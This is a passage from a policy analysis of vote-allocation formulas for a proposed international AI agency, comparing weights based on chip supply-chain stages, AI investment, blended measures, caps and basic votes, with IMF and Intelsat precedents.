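Value added depends on what customers pay for a product, which can be very different from what they would lose without it. SEMI (2026) puts the world market for chip materials at $73.2 billion in 2025. A material with sales of $1 billion would make up 1.4% of that market. If the materials stage had a weight of 5%, a country that produced all of this material would get 0.07% of the votes for it, even if every advanced chip factory would have to close without it.

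An agency could instead choose the stages that are hardest to replace and weight them equally. Suppose one country holds all of EUV lithography and no part of any other stage. It gets 20% of the votes if EUV is one of five equally weighted stages, but 5% if EUV has a weight of 5%. If decisions require 85% of the votes, the country can block them alone with 20% but not with 5%.

Weights based on value added would give EUV even less than 5%. Equipment carries a weight of 12%, and ASML had 23% of equipment sales in 2024, so all of ASML's products together, not just its EUV machines, would account for less than 3% of the votes.

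A plausible list of five stages is the design of AI processors, their fabrication, HBM, advanced packaging and EUV lithography. By headquarters, the United States has about 97% of AI processor design and Taiwan about 97% of fabrication, with China holding the other 3% of each. If HBM is split 70 to 30 between South Korea and the United States, and Taiwan has all of advanced packaging and the Netherlands all of EUV, the vote shares are:

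- Taiwan: (97 + 100) / 5 = 39.4%
- United States: (97 + 30) / 5 = 25.4%
- Netherlands: 100 / 5 = 20%
- South Korea: 70 / 5 = 14%
- China: (3 + 3) / 5 = 1.2%

Japan gets no votes, although it has about a quarter of the equipment market and dominates EUV photoresists. None of the five stages includes Tokyo Electron's machines or Japan's photoresists.

Other lists of stages are just as defensible. TSMC does both fabrication and advanced packaging, so a treaty could treat them as one stage. It could add design software and EUV photoresists, which would give Japan votes. Or it could add raw materials, such as the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. China has about 90% of these, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

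| Member | Value added | Five equal stages | Four: fabrication and packaging merged | Seven: design software and EUV photoresists added | Six: rare earths added to the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38% | 25% | 32% | 28% | 21% |
| Taiwan | 11% | 39% | 25% | 29% | 33% |
| Netherlands | 2–3% | 20% | 25% | 14% | 17% |
| South Korea | 12% | 14% | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| Japan | 12% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
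| China | 11% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 16% |
| All others | 13–14% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% |

The seven-stage column gives Japan the entire share for EUV photoresists. None of the lists gives the UAE or Saudi Arabia a separate share, and neither country has a known position in any of the five main stages.

Vote shares depend on which activities the formula counts and how it groups them, even when companies' output stays the same. Merging two of TSMC's activities lowers Taiwan's share by almost 15 percentage points. Adding rare earths raises China's share from 1% to 16%, enough to block a decision alone if it needs 85% of the vote.

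A stage can be hard to replace without being the one in shortest supply. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging held back AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its capacity, and that memory then became the tightest constraint. If the agency gave extra weight to whichever stage was scarcest, votes would have shifted from Taiwan to South Korea within a year. How hard a stage is to replace changes more slowly, because a new supplier has to master the technology as well as build the factory. Varadarajan and colleagues expect fabrication and packaging to spread to more countries but think equipment and design software are unlikely to do so.

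### Counting positions instead of measuring shares

A third option is to count how many parts of the supply chain each country takes part in. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) provides data to test this. The report, published in November 2026 by the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, covers 47 countries and territories. It divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. These extend well beyond chips, ranging from helium and chip design to data-centre capacity.

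A country has a position in an element if its companies supply that element, if production or operations take place on its territory, or both. The study records the two kinds of link separately. Switzerland has nine positions through companies based there but only one through activity on its territory. Vietnam has one through its companies and four through activity on its territory, including chip packaging and testing.

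If these two countries were an agency's only members and each position carried one vote, Switzerland would have 90% of the votes by headquarters and 20% by territory. Counting both links, it would have between 64% and 71%, depending on how many positions a country holds through both, since the study counts those only once. The choice between headquarters and territory therefore matters at least as much here as it does for factories.

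Basing votes on positions would let companies keep their sales figures private, because an inspector would only need to check whether a country takes part in an activity, not how much it produces. It would also count small suppliers that other formulas miss.

But it ignores market share. Several companies that supply the same element count as one position, and a company that supplies the whole world counts the same as one with a tiny share of the market. If EUV lithography is one element, ASML's monopoly would give the Netherlands one vote, as many as Vietnam gets for its packaging plants.

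Counting positions also narrows the differences between countries' vote shares. Suppose one country had a position in all 137 elements and each of the other 46 countries had positions in ten. The first country would have 137 of 597 votes, or 23%, even if its companies made almost everything. The United States and China both have several positions in most or all layers, so their vote shares would probably be much closer together than the 38% and 11% they get by value added.

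One way to reward sole suppliers would be to give each element one vote and divide it equally among the countries with a position in it. The Netherlands would then have the whole vote for EUV, while ten countries that supplied the same material would get a tenth of a vote each. In the supply-chain formula, each element would be a stage with a weight of 1/137, so EUV would be worth 0.7% of all votes, less than it could get by value added. A country with 90% of an element would also still get the same vote as a country with 1%.

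Some elements, such as public subsidies, standards bodies and the rules that govern data, aren't goods or services. If the agency counted them, a government might gain votes by starting a subsidy programme. The study works better as a checklist of stages that a treaty might include. Governments need one because the 117 policy documents that the researchers analysed omit a third of the elements.

### Should hard-to-replace suppliers get more votes?

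The main argument for extra votes is that these suppliers can disrupt AI development whether or not they have a say in the agency. To limit chip production, the agency would need the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales and South Korea to restrict HBM. A government with 3% of the votes has little reason to enforce decisions that hurt its largest company. Forethought's proposal uses similar reasoning to choose founding members.

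Customers' behaviour suggests this leverage is real. According to Epoch AI, HBM has been so scarce that large buyers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines to equip them. Extra votes for suppliers would also offset formulas based on computing power, which give the United States more than 70% of the votes.

A monopoly often depends on other monopolies. ASML's EUV machines, for example, need mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes. If the treaty divided the EUV stage equally between the mirrors and the finished machines, the Netherlands' share of the votes in the five-stage formula would fall from 20% to 10%, and Germany would get the other 10%. Liu and Turobov also caution that the location of a company's headquarters or factories does not prove that that country's government controls the activity.

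Extra votes could also discourage countries from making the supply chain safer. Varadarajan and colleagues cite at least 50 points in the chain where one region has more than 65% of the market, and they treat this as a weakness to correct. Under equal weights, a government would lose votes whenever a foreign competitor to its monopoly appeared, giving it a reason to block technology transfers.

The most serious objection is that the weights are political choices. With *n* equal stages, a monopoly in one stage is worth 100/*n*% of the votes. Every government would want its own speciality to be a separate stage and its rivals' specialities to be merged. The table above shows how much they could gain. If each of the 50 concentrated points became a stage, a monopoly worth 20% in the five-stage formula would be worth 2%.

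Supporters of value added can reply that published data leave much less room for this. The weights come from what companies earn, so dividing a stage doesn't change any country's total. Suppose the Netherlands has 25% of equipment, which carries a weight of 12%, so it gets 3 points. If the treaty makes EUV a separate stage with a weight of 2%, the Netherlands gets 2 points for EUV and 1 point for its 10% share of the remaining equipment, which still adds up to 3. Adding rare earths would also make little difference, as long as their value was small compared with that of chips.

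Weighting stages by value added is a good answer to the problem of how to divide the supply chain, but it does not reward suppliers for being hard to replace. An agency might try to do so by multiplying each stage's value-added weight by its concentration, measured as the sum of the squared national shares. With the 2022 data, this raises the American share from 38% to about 46% and lowers Taiwan's from 11% to just under 10%. The American share rises because logic design is both large and concentrated. ASML's monopoly is not visible in the data because the equipment stage covers much more than the machines ASML makes. The agency would need narrower stages to reward the Netherlands, but few narrow stages have published value-added data.

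Governments could also argue about which data to use. Epoch estimates that memory grew from about half the cost of an AI chip's components at the start of 2024 to two-thirds at the end of 2025, as designers put more memory in each chip. If votes followed component costs, and South Korea made 70% of HBM throughout, its vote share from HBM alone would have risen from 35% to 47% in two years. Weights based on published estimates of value added across the whole industry give South Korea 12%.

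The value-added table comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, and Boston Consulting Group, an American company. China would have grounds to object to votes based on their figures. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government body, also publishes national shares of value added in *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), with data up to 2024. But its figures combine chips with other electronic components and circuit boards, and they aren't broken down by stage. An agency would probably have to collect its own data from companies, under rules its members agreed on before they knew the results.

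## Votes by AI investment

Investment is the easiest measure to turn into votes, because the data are already in dollars and analysts publish new figures every year. Deciding which investments to count is harder. China would have less than 4% of the votes if the agency counted only private funding of AI companies, but between 14% and 21% if it counted spending on data centres.

Under this formula, votes depend on investment in companies and data centres outside the agency. Forethought's proposal also links votes to money, but its members buy equity in the project itself.

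| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Private funding | Venture capital and private equity for AI companies | Takeovers, stock-market listings, and what companies spend from their own profits |
| Capital spending | Data centres, their power supply and the chips inside them | Salaries, research and many leased buildings |
| Public spending | Government grants and contracts for AI | Tax breaks, and state money that reaches companies through banks or investment funds |
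| Sovereign funds' investment abroad | Stakes that state-owned funds buy in foreign AI companies and projects | What the same funds spend at home |

### Private funding of AI companies

The standard source is the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.88 billion in the United States, $12.41 billion in China and $344.66 billion worldwide. The data come from Quid, a company that searches news and business records for investments, and cover AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

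| Member | Private funding in 2025, $ billion | Vote share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.88 | 82.9% |
| China | 12.41 | 3.6% |
| United Kingdom | 5.90 | 1.7% |
| India | 4.09 | 1.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.03 | 0.6% |
| Singapore | 1.82 | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.78 | 0.5% |
| Japan | 1.11 | 0.3% |
| United Arab Emirates | About 0.57 | 0.2% |
| Taiwan, Netherlands, Malaysia | Under 0.97 each | Under 0.3% each |
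| Other EU states | 10–14 | 3–4% |
| Remainder | 13–19 | 4–5% |

Stanford HAI lists only the top fifteen countries. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia are not among them, so each received at most the $0.97 billion that went to Sweden, the fifteenth. The UAE figure is the country's total since 2013 minus the equivalent total in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025). It is probably close to the actual amount, because the same subtraction gives exactly the published 2025 figures for Japan and Singapore. Canada, Israel and Australia account for most of the remainder's votes.

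Taiwan and the Netherlands get small vote shares under this formula because companies like TSMC and ASML do not need venture capital. Both countries are indispensable to AI but have almost no AI start-ups.

Counting only investment in generative AI would concentrate the votes even more. Generative AI companies, which make systems that produce text, images or code, raised $170.87 billion in 2025. American companies received 95.8% of that and Chinese companies 0.9%. Adding takeovers, minority stakes and stock-market listings to all private AI funding gives a total of $581.69 billion, but Stanford HAI does not divide that total by country.

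### What private funding misses in China

Chinese AI companies get much of their money from sources that Quid does not count. One source is government guidance funds, which are state-run and meant to earn a return and serve official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

That total covers 24 years, so it can't be added directly to one year of private funding. Spread evenly, it comes to $7.7 billion a year, which would raise China's share in 2025 from 3.6% to 5.7%. If the funds had spent all of it in the last ten of those years, the average would be $18.4 billion a year and China's share 8.5%. Both estimates assume that spending continued at the same rate after 2023. They may also include some money twice, since a guidance fund can take part in a funding round that Quid records.

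Guidance funds affect the shares more when the formula counts cumulative investment. American companies have received 71% of all private funding since 2013 in the fifteen countries with the largest totals, and Chinese companies have received 12%. Adding the $184 billion in guidance funds to China's total changes the shares to 61% and 25%, although some of that state money dates from before 2013.

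The other missing source is companies' own profits. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). It planned to pay for much of this from the roughly $50 billion of profit it made in 2025. The part paid from profit would not count as private funding, because no outside investor is involved.

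Estimates of Chinese capital spending in 2025 vary. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, put spending by the leading technology companies at about $65 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms’ AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). Bank of America forecast $84–98 billion for the whole country, Fintech News Hong Kong reported. In the $98 billion case, government would provide more than half.

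American companies also spend their profits on data centres, so a fair comparison has to include that spending. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft were expected to spend an average of $94 billion in 2025, or $282 billion in total, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. The total leaves out Meta and Oracle but includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

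| What counts in 2025 | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private funding only | 82.9% | 3.6% | 13.5% |
| Plus guidance funds at $7.7 billion a year | 81.1% | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Plus guidance funds at $18.4 billion a year | 78.7% | 8.5% | 12.8% |
| Private funding plus capital spending: US $282 billion, China $65 billion | 82.1% | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| Private funding plus capital spending: US $282 billion, China $98 billion, including government | 78.4% | 15.2% | 6.4% |

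China's share ranges from under 4% to about 15%, while the American share moves by less than five points. The other members lose about half their votes in the last two rows, mainly because those rows include no capital spending for them. Including it would raise their shares and somewhat lower the American and Chinese shares.

### Capital spending on data centres

The figures for 2026 are much larger. Moody's expected China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion and the six largest American cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion, which would give China 15–17% of the combined total.

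A separate estimate from the research firm Rhodium Group gives a similar result. Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, reports that Rhodium expected 13 listed Chinese companies to double their spending on AI infrastructure to $139 billion, and put China's build-out at 15–20% of the American level, which would give China 13–17% of the two countries' total.

Calculating vote shares for a whole agency also requires a figure for total world investment. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), companies and governments were on course to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026, including about $670 billion by the biggest American technology companies. The $670 billion is well below Moody's estimate of $785 billion, partly because the two estimates cover different companies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives $650 billion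 for four of the American companies.

If the world total is $1 trillion, the United States has 67–79% of the votes, China 14–17% and everyone else 5–19%. The published totals don't divide that last share among the other twelve members. Rhodium's 13 companies do not include ByteDance because it is not listed on a stock exchange. Adding its full $70 billion would raise China's share to about 21%.

Spending is credited here to the country where the company is based. Microsoft has pledged to invest $17.5 billion in AI infrastructure in India. If it spent all of that in one year, crediting spending to the country where it occurs would shift almost two percentage points of the vote from the United States to India.

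Dollars invested are also only a rough measure of the computing capacity a country gains. Building a data centre costs less per megawatt in China, according to Caixin Global, so an investment formula would give China too few votes for the capacity it adds. But Chinese buyers have paid far more than others per unit of computing power for chips like the H20, which would raise China's votes relative to its capacity.

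Capital spending also leaves out many leases. The six American companies had about $1.2 trillion of data-centre lease commitments, including more than $820 billion for leases that had not yet started. A company that rents a building would earn its country fewer votes than one that builds the same data centre.

Forecasts are too unreliable to base votes on, so an agency should wait for audited accounts. UBS had expected worldwide AI spending of $480 billion in 2026, about half the later figure. Goldman Sachs expected China's top internet companies to invest more than $70 billion, while Moody's figure for a possibly larger group was at least twice that.

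### Public spending

Governments record AI spending so differently that vote shares based on it could vary widely depending on which figures are used. The US government spent about $5.9 billion on AI in 2024, made up of $5.05 billion in grants and $0.81 billion in contracts and similar agreements, according to Stanford HAI. European governments awarded contracts worth about $1.25 billion, but the European data leave out grants, and many of the contracts state a maximum value rather than the amount paid.

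If the United States and Europe were the only members, the American share would be 82% if the agency counted both grants and contracts, but 39% if it counted only contracts. Comparing only contracts is more consistent, but it ignores most of what the US government spends.

China would hold most of the votes under a formula based on public spending. Bank of America's forecast for 2025 included up to $56 billion from the Chinese government, according to Tech Wire Asia. That would be 89% of the combined total if added to the American and European figures for 2024. The comparison is unfair because the Chinese figure is a forecast of capital spending, while much of the American money goes to university research.

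The boundary between public and private investment is also unclear. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* reports an estimate that technology giants and the three big telecoms operators would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. The operators are state-owned, so their spending could count as either corporate or public. Adding this estimate to Bank of America's government figure would probably count some spending twice.

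### Gulf money at home and abroad

The Gulf states both attract foreign investors and invest heavily abroad, so their vote shares depend heavily on the attribution rule. The main Gulf investors are MGX (an Abu Dhabi company specialising in AI), Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Qatar Investment Authority. These calculations include Qatar in the remainder.

There appears to be no public total of what the three have paid into AI companies. Announcements usually give the size of a whole funding round, not each investor's contribution. A rule based on the investor's country would move 2.9 percentage points of the vote from the United States to the UAE for every $10 billion that an Emirati fund paid into American AI companies in 2025. A single investment of that size would raise the UAE from 0.2% to 3.1%, ahead of the United Kingdom.

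*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) reports that in 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and gained a seat on its board. Quid recorded $1.77 billion of private funding in the UAE that year. If that total includes Microsoft's money, the UAE's share for 2024 was 1.2% by location but only 0.2% by investor. Quid may instead have put the deal in its separate category for minority stakes, which would leave the UAE's share unchanged.

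The other large Gulf projects were still plans when Chavez described them in October 2025.

| Project | Amount | Country credited by location | Country credited by investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE data-centre campus | About $14.4 billion (Chavez's estimate) | UAE | UAE |
| Amazon and Humain's "AI Zone" | Over $5 billion | Saudi Arabia | United States and Saudi Arabia, in undisclosed proportions |
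| Humain's data centres with Nvidia chips | Up to about $6.4 billion (Chavez's estimate) | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia |

Counting all three projects as money spent in 2025 and adding them to private funding would give the UAE 4.0% of the votes by location and Saudi Arabia 3.6%. Without the projects, the shares are 0.2% and 0.6%. The projects depended on American export licences, and Chavez found no public record of a licence for any of them.

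A treaty would also need to define where money is "spent". Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that computing equipment makes up the large majority of a data centre's capital cost, so when Humain buys Nvidia chips for a site in Saudi Arabia, most of the money leaves the country. The treaty could credit that spending to the United States, where the payment goes, or to Saudi Arabia, where the data centre is built.

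### Pledges, large deals and averages

Governments and companies often announce sums that they intend to spend over many years. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. Counting all of it in 2025 would raise China's share of private funding from 3.6% to 31%. The founders of the American Stargate project said they would invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. Counting the full $500 billion in 2025, without the Chinese fund, would give the United States 93%. Members could gain votes just by announcing investments, so an agency should count only money that has been paid.

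Actual payments can also distort annual shares. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 was almost 12% of that year's world total. It raised the American share only from 80.7% to 82.9%, because the United States already had most of the funding.

A funding round of the same size would increase a smaller member's share far more. If a British company had raised another $40 billion in 2025, the United Kingdom's share would have risen from 1.7% to 11.9%, and the American share would have fallen to 74.3%.

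Capital spending can jump in the same way. ByteDance's proposed $70 billion was more than double what it spent in 2025, and that increase alone would add nearly three points to China's share. Companies can also pay for equipment well before it arrives. The Chinese financial site CFi, in a November 2026 report on Alibaba's and Tencent's earnings calls, said Tencent's managers had described prepayments in the second and third quarters of 2026 as abnormally high. Alibaba's quarterly capital spending fell by one-fourth over the same period. If an agency counted only a single quarter, China's share would vary greatly depending on which one it chose.

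A three-year average reduces these swings. The agency can either average a member's vote shares for the three years or divide the member's total investment over those years by the world total. The table uses the figures Stanford HAI first published for each year, starting with its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024).

| Member | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average of the three shares | Share of three-year total |
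|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70.0% | 72.3% | 82.9% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| China | 8.1% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| United Kingdom | 3.9% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| South Korea | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The second method is closer to the 2025 result, because 2025 accounts for 58% of the three years' money. The first gives each year equal weight, so it protects members whose share has fallen. With the imaginary British funding round, the United Kingdom's average share would rise from 2.9% to 6.3%, rather than to 11.9%, but the round would stay in the average for three years.

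Averaging over several years raises China's share under private funding, where it has been falling, but may lower it under capital spending. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* cites five-year totals of 5.36 trillion yuan for four American companies and 630 billion yuan for seven Chinese internet companies. China's share of the combined total is 10.5%, compared with 15–17% in Moody's figures for 2026. The gap is partly due to the absence of ByteDance from the seven companies, but the longer period also gives less weight to China's recent growth.

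The investment figures also change after publication because Quid keeps adding companies to its database. The world total for 2023 has risen from $95.99 billion to $104.34 billion since it was first published. Dividing the original American figure by the revised total would give the United States 64% for that year instead of 70%. The agency would have to take both figures from the same edition.

### Counting the same dollar twice

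Adding different kinds of investment together can count the same money more than once. Suppose an Emirati fund invests $10 billion in an American AI developer. The developer pays $6 billion of that to an American cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company spends $5 billion of that on a new data centre and chips. A formula that adds private funding to capital spending credits the United States with $15 billion, although the fund invested only $10 billion. If the agency also counts sovereign funds' investments abroad, the UAE gets credit for the same $10 billion, and the total rises to $25 billion.

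The overlap can grow if the investor is a chipmaker. It could invest $10 billion in a developer, receive the money back as payment for chips, and invest it again the following year. Private funding would total $20 billion over the two years, even though the chipmaker had invested the same $10 billion twice.

The overlap in 2025 was probably too small to change vote shares much. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $23 billion on computing power that year, most of it rented, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 report. Even if investors' money paid for all of it and cloud companies spent every dollar on data centres, subtracting the $23 billion from the American total in the fourth row of the table of Chinese estimates would lower the American share only from 82.1% to 81.5%.

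The overlap could grow as developers raise and spend more. It also favours countries where one company trains the models and another owns the data centres, as often happens in the United States. When Alibaba trains a model in a data centre that it paid for from its own profits, the money counts once, as capital spending. An agency could avoid the problem by counting only private funding or only capital spending. To count both, it would have to trace how much of the money spent on each data centre came from investors in AI developers, and companies rarely publish that.

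## Blended formulas, vote caps and basic votes

A formula with a single measure gives the largest vote share to the country that leads on it, which is the United States for compute and private funding, and Taiwan or China for chip factories. A treaty could instead average several measures, or adjust the result of a single measure by capping the largest member's vote share, giving every member the same number of basic votes, or using the square root of each member's capacity.

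### Averaging compute, fabrication and investment

A blended formula works like the supply-chain formula, with three measures in place of the stages:

v_i = w_C × C_i + w_F × F_i + w_I × I_i

Here C_i, F_i and I_i are member *i*'s shares of compute, fabrication and investment, and each w is the weight given to the corresponding measure. The inputs below are the stock of compute by location, private AI funding in 2025, and two versions of fabrication by location.

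| Member | Compute | Private funding | All wafers | Logic below 20 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 82.9% | 9.5% | 24% |
| China | 10% | 3.6% | 30% | 11% |
| Other twelve members | 18% | 13.5% | 60.5% | 65% |

If compute, chip production and investment have equal weight, and chip production is measured by all wafers, the United States has (72 + 82.9 + 9.5) / 3 = 54.8% of the votes. If compute has half the weight and the other two measures have a quarter each, it has 59.1%.

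| Member | Equal weights, all wafers | Half on compute, all wafers | Equal weights, logic below 20 nm | Half on compute, logic below 20 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 59.1% | 59.6% | 62.7% |
| China | 14.5% | 13.4% | 8.2% | 8.7% |
| Other twelve members | 30.7% | 27.5% | 32.2% | 28.6% |
| Taiwan's part of that | At least 5.7% | At least 4.3% | At least 15.0% | At least 11.3% |
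| South Korea's part of that | At least 5.5% | At least 4.1% | At least 3.8% | At least 2.9% |

The figures for Taiwan and South Korea are minimums because neither has a separate compute estimate. With equal weights, each percentage point of the world's compute that either country holds would add a third of a percentage point to its vote share.

China's share depends more on how fabrication is defined than on the weights. Under equal weights, measuring fabrication by advanced logic instead of all wafers lowers its share by more than six points, while giving compute half the weight lowers it by about one. The United States keeps a majority in all four versions. If all wafers are counted and fabrication and funding split the remaining weight equally, the US share falls below half only when compute has less than about 15% of the weight.

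Measuring investment by capital spending instead of private funding would bring the American share closer to half. The 2026 estimates of capital spending gave the United States 67–79% and China 14–17%. With equal weights and all wafers counted, the resulting vote shares are 49.5–53.5% for the United States and 18–19% for China.

The Netherlands gets almost nothing from any of these blends because none of them counts chipmaking equipment. Adding the five hard-to-replace stages of the supply chain as a fourth measure, with a quarter of the weight, would give the Netherlands five percentage points and reduce the American share from 54.8% to 47.5%. If the fourth measure used value added instead, the Netherlands would get less than one percentage point and the United States would have 50.6%.

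Supporters of blending can argue that no single measure captures a country's importance to AI, and that a blend is harder to manipulate. The hypothetical $40 billion British funding round raised the United Kingdom's share of investment by about ten points, but it would add 3.4 points to its share in an equally weighted blend. The weights are still political choices, as they are in a supply-chain formula.

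Taiwan's status could also affect these results more than the weights do. Taiwan is not a member of the IMF or the World Bank, whose datasets call it "Taiwan Province of China" and "Taiwan, China", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). If an AI agency followed those labels and counted Taiwan's factories as China's, China's share in the equally weighted blend with advanced logic would rise from 8.2% to at least 23.2%. The Asian Development Bank is a different precedent because both Taiwan and China are members.

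### Why the formula averages percentages

The world had about 44 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, chip factories could process 33.7 million wafers a month, and private AI funding in 2025 came to about $345 billion. Adding these numbers would make vote shares depend on the units. If the treaty stated funding in dollars, funding would far outweigh the other two measures, and the United States would get 82.9% of the votes, the same as its share of funding. If the treaty stated funding in billions of dollars, funding would add only 345 to a total of almost 78 million, and the American share would be 45%.

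Percentages avoid this problem because they have no units. They also keep the weights fixed when one measure grows faster than another. In a simple sum of H100-equivalents and wafers, compute would now make up 57% of the total. If compute grew 3.3-fold in a year and wafer capacity grew 5%, compute's share would rise to 80% without anyone deciding to give it more weight.

The IMF converts its data to shares of the world total for its own blended formula, even though it first calculates all of them in the same unit, the special drawing right (SDR). The formula guides members' quotas, which are their financial commitments to the Fund and the main source of their votes. The IMF's *Reform of Quota and Voice in the International Monetary Fund* (2008) gives it as:

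calculated quota share = (0.5 × Y + 0.3 × O + 0.15 × V + 0.05 × R)^0.95

Y is a member's share of world GDP, and O is its share of payments to and from other countries. V measures how much its receipts and capital flows vary, and R is its share of official reserves. The GDP measure is a blend of 60% GDP at market exchange rates and 40% GDP adjusted for price differences between countries. The exponent of 0.95 slightly narrows the gaps between large and small members, and the Fund then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

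Even with percentages, the treaty has to specify how to calculate votes when a country stays out. Suppose China does not join an agency that uses the equally weighted blend with all wafers. If the agency recalculates each measure without China and then averages them, the United States has 59.9% of the votes. If it removes China's votes from the finished blend, the United States has 64.1%. The first method keeps the weights that members agreed on, while the second lowers the effective weight of fabrication because China's share of wafers is far larger than its share of compute or funding.

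Members holding 85% of the votes must approve any change to IMF quotas, so the formula does not set them automatically. The 2008 reform left many quotas far from what the formula would give. China's share of world GDP rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it still has only about 6% of the votes, compared with about 16.5% for the United States. The 2008 formula was still current in April 2026, although members had agreed to work on a new one, according to the IMF (2026).

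### A 40% cap

The three adjustments that follow start from the compute split of 72% for the United States, 10% for China and 18% for everyone else. A 40% cap takes 32 percentage points from the United States, which the agency has to give to other members. If it shares them in proportion to the votes that those members already have, each share grows by the same factor:

- China: 10 × 60/28 = 21.4%
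- All others: 18 × 60/28 = 38.6%

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, also limited each governor on its board to 40% of the votes but divided any excess equally among the other governors, according to JAXA's *Article IX*, the treaty text on the website of Japan's space agency. If nine other members have 2% of the compute each, equal sharing gives China and each of the nine an extra 3.2 points. China then has 13.2% instead of 21.4%, and the nine together have 46.8%.

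Proportional sharing can also fail completely. Under the supplier rule, which credits chips to the country of the company that sold them, the United States has about 95%, China 5% and everyone else nothing. Capping the United States at 40% and sharing the excess in proportion would give China 60%, which is also over the cap. With equal sharing among the same ten members, China would have 10.5% and each of the others 5.5%.

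Equal sharing requires a rule about who counts as a recipient. Intelsat shared the excess among governors, not countries, and aimed for a board of about twenty governors. Members too small for their own seat could combine investment shares to get one. At least five members from the same region could also form a group and apply for one of a few seats that required no minimum investment. Each group received one part of the excess, however many countries it represented.

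A cap also changes what members gain by building more data centres. With proportional sharing, extra American compute has no effect on anyone's votes while the United States is above 40%. China's vote share depends only on its compute relative to that of the other members below the cap. If those members doubled their compute and China's stayed the same, China's vote share would fall from 21.4% to 13.0%. With equal sharing, American growth still matters, because it increases the part of the vote that is divided equally. If the United States rose from 72% to 80% of the compute, China's vote share would fall from 13.2% to 11.1%, and that of each of the nine smaller members would rise from 5.2% to 5.4%.

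Intelsat's 40% cap began with its permanent agreements in 1973, after years of an American majority. Its first agreements had limited new members to a combined 17% of the votes, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control because it wanted the public-relations benefits of an international organisation. American leaders might make a similar trade over AI, though they would be giving up control of a technology with far greater military and economic value.

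Intelsat also limited which uses of its satellites earned votes. International public telecommunications counted, but domestic services counted only in special cases, such as links across the high seas. An AI agency could similarly count only the chips that train the most advanced models, which might reduce a large member's share without a formal cap.

If an agency used both a cap and a blend, the vote shares would depend on which it applied first. Capping the United States after blending compute, funding and all wafers equally would leave it with 40% of the vote, China with 19.3% and the others with 40.7%. Capping only the compute measure before blending would leave the United States with 44.1%, because its large share of private funding would still count in full.

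### Basic votes

If basic votes, which are the same for every member, make up b% of all votes and the agency has n members, the formula is:

v_i = b/n + (1 − b/100) × s_i

Here s_i is member *i*'s share of capacity. With 100 members and 72% of the compute, the United States has:

0.01b + (1 − b/100) × 72 = 72 − 0.71b

The United States loses its majority only if basic votes exceed about 31% of all votes. This threshold changes little with the number of members. It is 34% with 14 members, and it can't fall below 30.6% however many countries join.

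The IMF divides a much smaller proportion, 5.502% of all votes, equally among its members, according to the amendment text in the Irish Statute Book. With 191 members, each gets about 0.03%. In an AI agency with 100 members, the same proportion would lower the American share only from 72% to 68.1%.

The effect on the United States within the IMF is also small. Its quota is SDR 83.0 billion, according to the IMF's country page, or 17.4% of the total of about SDR 477 billion. This is less than one percentage point above its share of votes. Members approved a 50% increase in quotas in December 2023, according to the IMF (2023), but some had not completed their domestic approvals by April 2026.

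Until the 2008 reform took effect, each IMF member had 250 basic votes plus one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota. Because the 250 never changed, basic votes became a smaller share of the total each time quotas rose. The reform tripled basic votes and fixed their share of the total, so their number now adjusts automatically when quotas or membership change.

An AI agency would have an even greater need to fix basic votes as a proportion of the total. Suppose it had 100 members and gave each one 26 basic votes, plus one vote for every 1,000 H100-equivalents the member had. Basic votes would make up 5.6% of the total at the mid-2026 level of compute. If compute then grew 3.3-fold a year, their proportion would fall to 1.8% after one year and 0.5% after two.

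A member gains from basic votes only if its share of capacity is below the average. In an agency with 100 members the average is 1%, so China and the United States both lose vote share. If basic votes were 31% of the total, China would have 7.2% of the votes and the 98 smaller members together would have 42.8%.

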